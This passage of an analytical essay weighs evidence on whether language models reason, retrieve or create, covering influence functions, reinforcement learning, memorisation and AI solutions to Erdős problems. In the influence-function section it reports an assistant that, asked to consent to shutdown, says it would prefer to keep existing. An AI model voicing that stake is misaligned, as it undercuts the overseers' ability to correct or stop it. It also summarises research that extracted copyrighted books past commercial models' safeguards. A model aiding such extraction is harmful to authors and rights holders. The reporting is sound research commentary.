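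None of these networks learned from language. The orbit model trained on positions, the kind of direct record of the world that critics say language models lack, and it still did not learn Newton's law. Language models, by contrast, have that law in their training text. Vafa and colleagues tested three from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each got a planet's path and the force at ten points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in 440 more values. Most results were poor. A model trained on text that states a law may therefore fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models have been superseded. The models also had to write out the values themselves, though a short program could have tried an inverse-square law on the ten known points and filled in the rest.

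### Can language carry numbers?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a description loses information that no later model can restore. They cite experiments in which people, even experienced tasters, often did little better than chance at matching wines to other people's written descriptions of them.

Suppose D is an insurer's full record of claims, T(D) is a written summary and Y is the answer a model gives after reading the summary. Let η be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the right answer once someone has read the summary, and m the number of possible answers. Then

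P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

If there are 1,025 possible answers and the summary leaves 6 bits of uncertainty, any model that relies on the summary will be wrong at least half of the time, since (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. A larger model can't do better, because the formula doesn't depend on the model.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to a human actuary who has read only the summary. It also applies only if the model never sees the record. A spreadsheet can be saved as text, and a model that reads that text loses no information. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that real records are often too big to fit in a model's input, as they are for a company network with millions of connections a day.

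An agent doesn't have to read the whole record, though. If someone asks for the average claim in each of the past ten years, it can write a database query that runs on the original figures. The answer then depends on D directly, so the proof no longer applies. Vandeventer and colleagues call tool use the strongest objection to their position, but then say that it is their position, because the database does the reasoning and the language model is only an interface. This concedes the point that matters here, which is that an agent with a database can get the right figure, whichever component does the reasoning. The model also has to decide what to calculate, which is often the harder part of the job.

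The objection about consistency is stronger. A model that writes its own code may write a different program tomorrow, and a bank or hospital needs to know how its figures were calculated. But staff can read a program, save it and rerun it on the same records, which is more than they can do with an answer the model produces directly. The remaining risk is that the program calculates the wrong thing, for instance by counting reopened claims twice, a mistake human analysts also make.

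The paper predicts that models will become more fluent faster than they become reliable with numbers. It says every generation of models has followed this pattern, but offers no measurements across generations. Its main practical example is a system that detects network intruders, in which a specialised model makes the decisions and a language model only writes the reports. The system did well against other specialised detectors, but the paper reports no comparison with a language model that could run code. The three authors have a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with a company that sells the kind of system they recommend.

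### Languages with only one reading

Code also offers a way round ambiguity. "Every student solved a problem" can mean that each student solved at least one problem, or that there was one problem they all solved. In logical notation, these are different formulas:

- ∀s ∃p Solved(s, p): for every student s, there is a problem p that s solved.
- ∃p ∀s Solved(s, p): there is a problem p that every student s solved.

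Neither formula is ambiguous, and models can write both. They can also write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. Once the program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model understood English or thought in words.

The program can't check that the formula matches what the person meant. If a model picks the wrong reading of the sentence about students, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. A less obvious mistake is a careless condition, which can make a difficult problem trivial. For example, any claim that every prime number between 24 and 28 has some property is true, because there are no such primes.

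Formal language can confine ambiguity to a much smaller part of a text, though it doesn't remove it. To trust a long formal proof, a mathematician needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. This works less well for software, where a complete description of what a program should do may be as long as the program.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that could be checked in the proof assistant Lean, but people first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

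### Learning from what happens next

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use AlphaProof to show how a system can go beyond human examples. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to judge its attempts. Silver and Sutton expect the most capable systems to learn mainly in this way, from long streams of their own actions and results. Results can show what a person can't judge in advance, such as whether a cake recipe that looks good will work.

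Sutton was harsher about language models in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so nothing that happens can show them they were wrong. He said predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it doesn't involve changing anything outside the system, and he doubted that imitating people was even a good starting point for learning from experience.

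This is a fair description of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning a model does learn from the consequences of its actions, such as a program that fails its tests. Developers have in effect adopted Sutton's method while rejecting his view of where to start, and the results so far favour them. The models that now write software and prove theorems began by imitating human text, then got better at these tasks through trial and error. Someone might still build a stronger system that learns from experience alone, but no such system has matched the range of tasks that language models can do.

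Sutton's objection also predicts that models will not learn on the job, and this prediction has held up much better. Reinforcement learning mostly stops before release, and it works best where a computer can score the result, as with code and proofs. A shop owner learns over several years which suppliers to trust, but an agent with frozen weights gets better at judging them only as far as its notes help.

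## Is a model's output retrieved from human writing?

Sutton criticises language models for imitating people, but others think this is what makes them useful. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have recorded, not an intelligent agent in the making. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. If they are right, there is a good deal of truth in step 4 of the sceptical argument, that models only retrieve and recombine what people have written.

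### The cultural technology thesis

A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, gives people access to information that others have produced. A social technology, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, condenses what many people know or want into something that others can act on. When the price of flour rises, a baker can order less, but the price is a *lossy* summary because the baker can't tell from it whether the cause is a drought or a war. Farrell and colleagues think large models are both kinds of technology. They give access to recorded culture, as a library catalogue does, and they also reorganise it, so that a user can turn a simple argument into flowery metaphor or ornate prose into plain language.

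People and other animals, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues don't expect language models to acquire these capacities by growing larger, but they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have them one day, since human brains have them.

In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell links the doubt that models can make discoveries to their lack of contact with the world. A child who wants to know what makes a toy light up can press things until it does, while a model has only the record of what other people tried. He adds that people do much of their thinking with ready-made formulas, so a machine that combines those formulas in new ways might still achieve a lot.

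Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the article, is blunter. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) compares the fear of uncontrollable language models to nightmares about card catalogues going feral. On his account, a model estimates the probability of every stretch of text, and a prompt narrows this down to the text likely to follow it. Most prompts appear nowhere in the training data, so the model has to treat some different-looking contexts as similar and draw on what followed those, which statisticians call smoothing.

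In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi argued that generative AI is mechanised tradition. It retrieves and synthesises information by formula, and he counts formulas as traditions. Much of human culture is formulaic too, which he thinks is fine. He takes from the historian Jacques Barzun a distinction between *intelligence*, which dies with its owner, and *intellect*, which people store up and pass on. The alphabet belongs to intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks models supply intellect. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly describes what models do as "approximate retrieval".

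In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when a situation is rare. They also say that someone with access to a model and its training text could trace an output back to the people whose writing it came from.

Smoothing makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can say the model drew on similar questions for any new answer. Like step 4, the thesis can be tested only with a narrower definition of "retrieval".

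### What researchers can look for

| What the model does | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies word for word | It continues the Gettysburg Address | The same long string of words appears in the training text |
| Retrieves a fact | It gives the height of Everest in a fresh sentence | The documents that did most to produce the answer contain the fact |
| Reuses a method | It finds the slope of a line through two points that no document mentions | The documents that did most show the method with other numbers, and the same documents matter for many such questions |
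| Recombines | It explains slopes in the style of a sports commentary | Different documents account for different parts, and none contains the whole |

A catalogue can supply the first two. It can also direct a reader to a textbook that explains slopes, but the reader still has to do the calculation. A model that does the calculation does something a catalogue can't, even if it learned the method from people.

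### How much do models copy?

In the standard test for copying, researchers give a model 50 tokens from its training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports results for 200 books and 14 models. The amount memorised varied widely, but Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B seemed to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and got a very close copy of the whole book. They found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them.

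Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial models, which have safeguards against this. They counted only long, nearly exact passages. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures don't show which model memorised more of the book. They are also far from typical. Most of the experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that a Llama model was known to have memorised.

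A model can't store all of its training text this way. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes a token, so the text is over 400 times larger than the model. Compression could make up only part of that difference. The extraction experiments asked models to continue a known text, so they don't measure how often models copy when a user asks for something else.

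Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that looks for copying in a model's ordinary output by searching trillions of training tokens for exact matches, which a small change can break. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables, so that "total = price + tax" might become "bill = cost + duty". It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in its results.

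Exact matching also misses some copied prose. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings. But the model had an 82% chance of producing the passage with at most five small edits, and one version with a single edit accounted for most of that probability. A text may therefore still be copied when a search finds no match. Short matches don't prove copying, since many documents share the same common phrases.

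### How influence functions work

A researcher could find out whether a document affected an answer by removing it from the training data, training the model again and seeing how the answer's probability changed. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the document, θ stands for the model's weights, L is the prediction penalty on the document and f is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The symbol ∇ gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the weights move. The calculation has three parts:

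1. ∇L(z, θ) shows which way the document pushes the weights.
2. H⁻¹ shows how far they would actually move, given the resistance from the rest of the data.
3. ∇f(θ) shows what that movement does to the answer's probability.

Suppose a model has only one weight. Increasing it lowers the penalty on the document at a rate of 2, so ∇L is −2, and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. The curvature H is 4, so the influence is −3 × 1/4 × (−2) = 1.5. With N training documents, adding another copy of this one would raise the log-probability by about 1.5/N.

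For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used several approximations to make the calculation possible at this size, such as treating the layers as independent. They studied only the effects of pre-training and searched only part of the training data.

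These estimates are open to doubt. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the technique did poorly in most of its tests. One reason it gives is that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. However, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the highest-ranked documents from a smaller set of training data and retraining the model on the rest reduced its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. The rankings therefore seem to be informative, though any single score may be wrong.

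### A scene from Arthur C. Clarke

In one of Grosse and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant asked to consent to being shut down replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential documents merely shared words with this reply. One was about how Anglicans in the United States chose their first bishop after the Revolution. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top document was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the computer Hal talks with the crew who are about to leave him.

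Shalizi used the same scene in his talk to illustrate information retrieval. It does suggest that the model learned its reply partly from fiction about computers. But the reply wasn't in the novel, and no single document did much to produce it. An influence of 1 means one extra copy of a document would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as probable. In the eight examples that Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Yet the answers were long enough that training must have raised their probabilities by far more than a factor of 2.7.

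But low scores don't rule out retrieval. When the model completed the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, which it had clearly memorised, the most influential document scored only 0.009, because so many documents quote that sentence that one more copy makes hardly any difference. The contents of the top documents are more revealing than their scores. For this and other famous passages, the top 100 documents all contained a nearly identical passage. Grosse and colleagues looked through many of the assistant's ordinary answers and found no clear case where it had copied a whole sentence from the training data.

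Another of their results fits the catalogue comparison better. They invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and estimated how much training on different versions of it would help the model supply the name. Versions that put the office before the name helped, but those that began with the name helped no more than the name alone, as if the model had learned nothing about who held the office. A catalogue that lists books only by title has the same weakness, because a reader who knows only the author can't look anything up.

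### Facts and methods

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions and how they solve simple mathematical problems. For two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they ranked five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple equations. They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer.

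For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Some of the documents containing answers were in Spanish or Portuguese, so the models were retrieving facts rather than English sentences. For reasoning questions, they found the answer 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. They counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another, which together answer (7 − 4) × 7.

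The documents that mattered most for reasoning often showed how to solve the problem. The slope of a line through two points is

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included an explanation of this method in mathematics or code. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, since a page about Everest doesn't help with the opening date of a library.

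The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so the models could have retrieved their answers from documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but weren't in the top 500. The models apparently relied more on other documents even though these answers were available. But the problems were very easy and the models were small ones from 2024, so the results can't show how a current model writes a long proof, or how often models repeat memorised answers to well-known problems.

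"Retrieved from human writing" is ambiguous. The models probably learned the slope formula from people, but that one formula answers an unlimited number of questions that nobody has written down. Models can also learn some of the underlying skills without human writing. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that this early training improved what they learned later. This is evidence that a model's skill at handling information doesn't have to come from the same documents as the information.

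### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The evidence so far concerns pre-training. Reinforcement learning could make the thesis false, because a program that checks answers can reward a solution no person has written. Shalizi mentions in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model fit a different distribution from that of its training text, but he doesn't pursue the point.

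Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training gives models new abilities or makes them better at using those they have. They compared each trained model with its *base model*, the version before reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

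pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The invented numbers in this table show how training can raise a model's score on one attempt but lower its score on many attempts. All figures are percentages.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2 | 60 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Problem B | 2 | 0 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 30 | 99.4 | 50 |

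Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and kinds of problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models matched or overtook them with many. The team concluded that the base models already had all the lines of reasoning the trained models used, and that training had removed some others. If so, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it learned from text.

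A base model can also reach the right answer in this test by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions. But whether a solution is "present in the base model" is a matter of degree. A program that makes random chess moves has some tiny probability of playing any game a champion could play, but nobody would say it has the champion's skill.

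Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME problems, a base model with 7 billion weights caught up with its trained version, but one with 32 billion never did. The paper also warns that pass@k depends on the settings used to generate answers. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed clearly ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, while the lead of a much smaller one shrank. That test stopped at 16 attempts, too few to show whether the larger base models would have caught up.

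The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used a family of programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. The base model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, attempted each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was very probably below 1 in 4,000. An all-or-nothing score would have given the model nothing to learn from, so the researchers trained it in stages. It then solved all 100 test puzzles, none of which were among its 742 training puzzles.

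This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing abilities reliable. The model may still have built its solutions from small programming steps learned from human code, and a family of artificial puzzles is a narrow case. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* agrees that the gains in mathematics seem to come largely from what the base model could already do.

Even so, greater reliability can make new tasks possible. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. The base model in the table would need someone to pick the correct answer out of 256, and most jobs have nobody to do that.

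Reinforcement learning also weakens Farrell's reason for doubting that models can discover things, since a model trained this way learns from its own attempts as well as from the record of other people's. But it usually makes those attempts on a computer program rather than in the physical world. Whether recombination and trial and error can produce important new knowledge is a separate question.

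### Could a retrieval system act as an agent?

Even if everything a model produces is reorganised human writing, a system that uses the model can do a job by retrieving the right procedure and executing it, because human writing contains an enormous number of procedures for getting things done. Shalizi infers from the retrieval thesis that models aren't agents and don't reason or plan. He says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of one, but a harness can carry out the commands in that text.

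Shalizi also says that models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. That is plausible for a model that answers once and stops. But an agent told to make a program pass its tests runs them, reads the errors, changes the code and tries again until they pass. A thermostat runs the same kind of loop when it keeps the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature. Unlike a card catalogue, the whole system of model, harness and instruction has a goal in this sense.

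The comparison with bureaucracies also suggests that a social technology can act. A tax office processes information according to rules that other people wrote, and it can seize a house. Farrell and Shalizi would say that people have mistakenly treated such institutions as intelligent agents for centuries. They may be right that institutions have no intentions of their own, but institutions can still do a great deal without them.

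Shalizi himself tells a story that suggests retrieval need not exclude reasoning. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to run Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, but their computer hadn't arrived. They wrote the program's routines and the axioms of logic on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person followed their card when another routine called for it, and together they proved the theorems.

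If Farrell and Shalizi are right about what models are, the more serious limit is that models will do worst in rare situations. This matters more for an agent than for a catalogue, because an agent's mistakes can be harder to undo. An agent that mistakes an unusual payment for an ordinary one may have sent the money before anyone notices. How serious the limit is depends on how often unusual cases arise in a given job and how often the agent recognises them. It would also affect a superintelligence more than an ordinary office assistant, since exceeding the best people at nearly everything means working on problems with few or no examples.

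## Can recombining human knowledge produce new knowledge?

If models do worst where examples are rare, discovery should be their weakest point, because a discovery has no earlier example. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of reaching an original idea. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that people had kept apart, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted style or theory, such as a new theorem about triangles. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules of the style or theory, as Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai did in the nineteenth century. They dropped the long-held assumption that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, and worked out a geometry with many such lines.

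A system that only recombines existing knowledge can still combine ideas in new ways. It can probably explore a theory too, since a new theorem follows from axioms and methods that mathematicians already had. Even non-Euclidean geometry kept most of Euclid's axioms. So a sceptic who says that models only recombine needs to say which discoveries they can't make as a result. The best candidates are discoveries that change the rules of a field. Collins has something close to this in mind when he denies that models can coin the new language a science needs. Such changes are rare in human science too, but a superintelligence would have to be at least as good at making them as the best people are.

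Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who works out one of Euclid's proofs unaided has had only the first kind of idea. It is often hard to tell whether a model worked something out or got it from its training data.

### A formula for creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, claims to have found a mathematical limit. *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025, starts from the usual definition of a creative product as one that is both novel and effective. Suppose a word is as effective as it is probable, so that its effectiveness is p, and its novelty is 1 − p. Multiplying the two gives its creativity:

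C = p × (1 − p)

Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09. The highest possible score is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Cropley places this ceiling at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. In a University of South Australia press release (2025), he says that reaching expert level would take a new architecture whose ideas are not tied to past statistical patterns.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on wrongly treating probability as effectiveness. People often write that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so a model of their writing will give "twice" a high probability, although the sentence is false and would be a bad guide for anyone sheltering under a tree.

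The formula also gives strange results for anything longer than a word. Suppose a model writes a correct proof 1,000 tokens long and gives each token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If that number measures effectiveness, the proof scores almost zero, as does every other long text. Scoring each token separately gives 0.09 every time, whether or not the theorem is new.

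The quantity 1 − p also does not measure the novelty that matters, which is difference from what people have already written. The small Qwen3 model that learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles through reinforcement learning came to give a high probability to solutions it had never seen. Such a solution can score close to 1 on both effectiveness and novelty. The blog Scifolio (2025) also concludes that Cropley's result holds only under his own assumptions.

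The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that models tend to give everyone the same ideas. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts. This is a drawback for a company that wants a hundred different toys, but it matters less to someone who needs only one good idea and has a reliable way to recognise it.

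Cropley also says that a skilled person can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a language model never will (quoted by Landymore in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*). Mathematics is a good place to test this prediction, because specialists or a proof checker can establish whether a proof works, however probable its words were.

### Solutions that were already in print

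The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some trivial and some famous. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

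"Found solutions" can mean working out a proof or finding a paper that contains one, and many readers thought it meant working out a proof. The episode was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the search was useful, because mathematicians can easily overlook relevant papers when they are scattered across journals and describe the same idea in different words. Farrell and Shalizi think models are good at this kind of retrieval.

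Within months there were cases that retrieval alone didn't explain. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the first autonomous solution to an Erdős problem on 4 January 2026. He called a later one "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. He thought earlier proofs might have influenced that solution, but described its argument as "rather different" from theirs. Tao also warned that people publicise successes and rarely report failures. A database of attempts showed a success rate of 1 to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems.

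### Problem 1196

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} isn't. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that he didn't know which problem he had solved. The model took about 80 minutes to find the argument and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

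Experts were more impressed by the proof's method than by how quickly it was found. According to Physics World, human mathematicians had followed Erdős in framing the problem in terms of probability theory, while the model started from a different place and produced a proof less than a page long. Tao said the proof revealed a connection nobody had described between the way integers break down into factors and Markov processes, which are chains of random steps where each step depends only on the current state. He thought this connection could matter well beyond the problem. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University said the proof was fit for "The Book", where Erdős imagined God kept the most elegant proof of every theorem.

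This is combinational creativity of a high order. Both halves of the connection were in the literature, and Markov processes are more than a century old, but the specialists who knew the problem best had not seen the two combined this way. *A formula from another field opened Erdős problem* rightly describes the novelty as an expert assessment, since a proof checker can't establish that an approach is new, and somebody could still find an old paper with the same first step.

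### Old tools and an 80-year-old conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. In 1946 Erdős conjectured, roughly, that the maximum number of such pairs grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number grows like n^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive constant. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that ε could be more than 0.014. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

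Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing tools, though apparently no one had used them on this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts said a proof that Erdős was right would have been more valuable, because it would probably have needed new insights that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

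The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* (2026) plays down the model's originality. It says the model used strategies that mathematicians had already written about, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep trying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. That may be a fair description of how it succeeded, but the article also says a graduate student who had done this would be a celebrity. If persistence with known methods can overturn an 80-year-old conjecture, then being limited to recombining existing knowledge doesn't much restrict what a system can discover.

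### How reviewers look for the source of an idea

Tao places AI solutions on a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a proof from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in a way that would count as proper research if a person did it. Reviewers usually can't inspect the model to see which happened, because influence functions would need its weights and training text, which companies keep private. Instead, they mostly look for the proof's decisive step, search for earlier papers that contain it, ask people who would know of any, and compare dates.

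Judging a result's novelty takes time, and the verdict can change. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra, including one on the soficity problem in group theory. Scientific American reports that this result at first looked more novel than it was. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Finding the two papers changed the proof's place on Tao's spectrum, but nobody found the theorem itself in either of them.

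Another approach uses problems whose solutions have never been online. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have already solved but not published. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 answers to ten problems. Thirty referees judged the answers for correctness, novelty and citations without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

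Reviewers also have to check that the model solved the intended problem. In one project, an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which belonged to seven different problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), it unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Whether it solved problem 741 depends on what Erdős meant by "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Numbers with an even number of digits, for example, make up 91% of the numbers up to 99, 9% of those up to 999 and 91% of those up to 9,999. The share never settles, so the set has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11. The agent disproved part of problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

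### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

To get evidence that didn't depend on press releases, Adamczewski (of the research group Epoch AI) and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, so a program can check the answer. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture alone, without internet access, in one attempt costing at most $300 and lasting at most 72 hours. The checker rejects any proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial.

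A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. The table, based on the paper and on Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), includes all of these attempts, so it doesn't show benchmark scores.

| Problem | Question, roughly | Astra's answer | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
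|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours, however few links one must cut to make each finite part two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from n numbers involve far more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
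| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth rate for some problem about avoiding a pattern in networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. It asks how small the largest number can be as a fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the set. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, and its largest number is half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also qualifies, and its largest number is only about 0.44 × 2⁴. For larger sets, the best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Erdős, who first posed the problem in 1931 at the age of 18, thought the fraction could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra proved that it can if the set is large enough. The proof constructs a series of matrices,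 or grids of numbers, with special properties. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026, so Astra can't have memorised one. After a quick first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. They don't claim that these arguments contain significant new ideas. A small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to judge whether an idea is new.

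The success rate was low. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, and all of them failed. The whole set of attempts cost over $220,000. The Lean requirement may hide some mathematical ability, though, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

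The low rate didn't last long either. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

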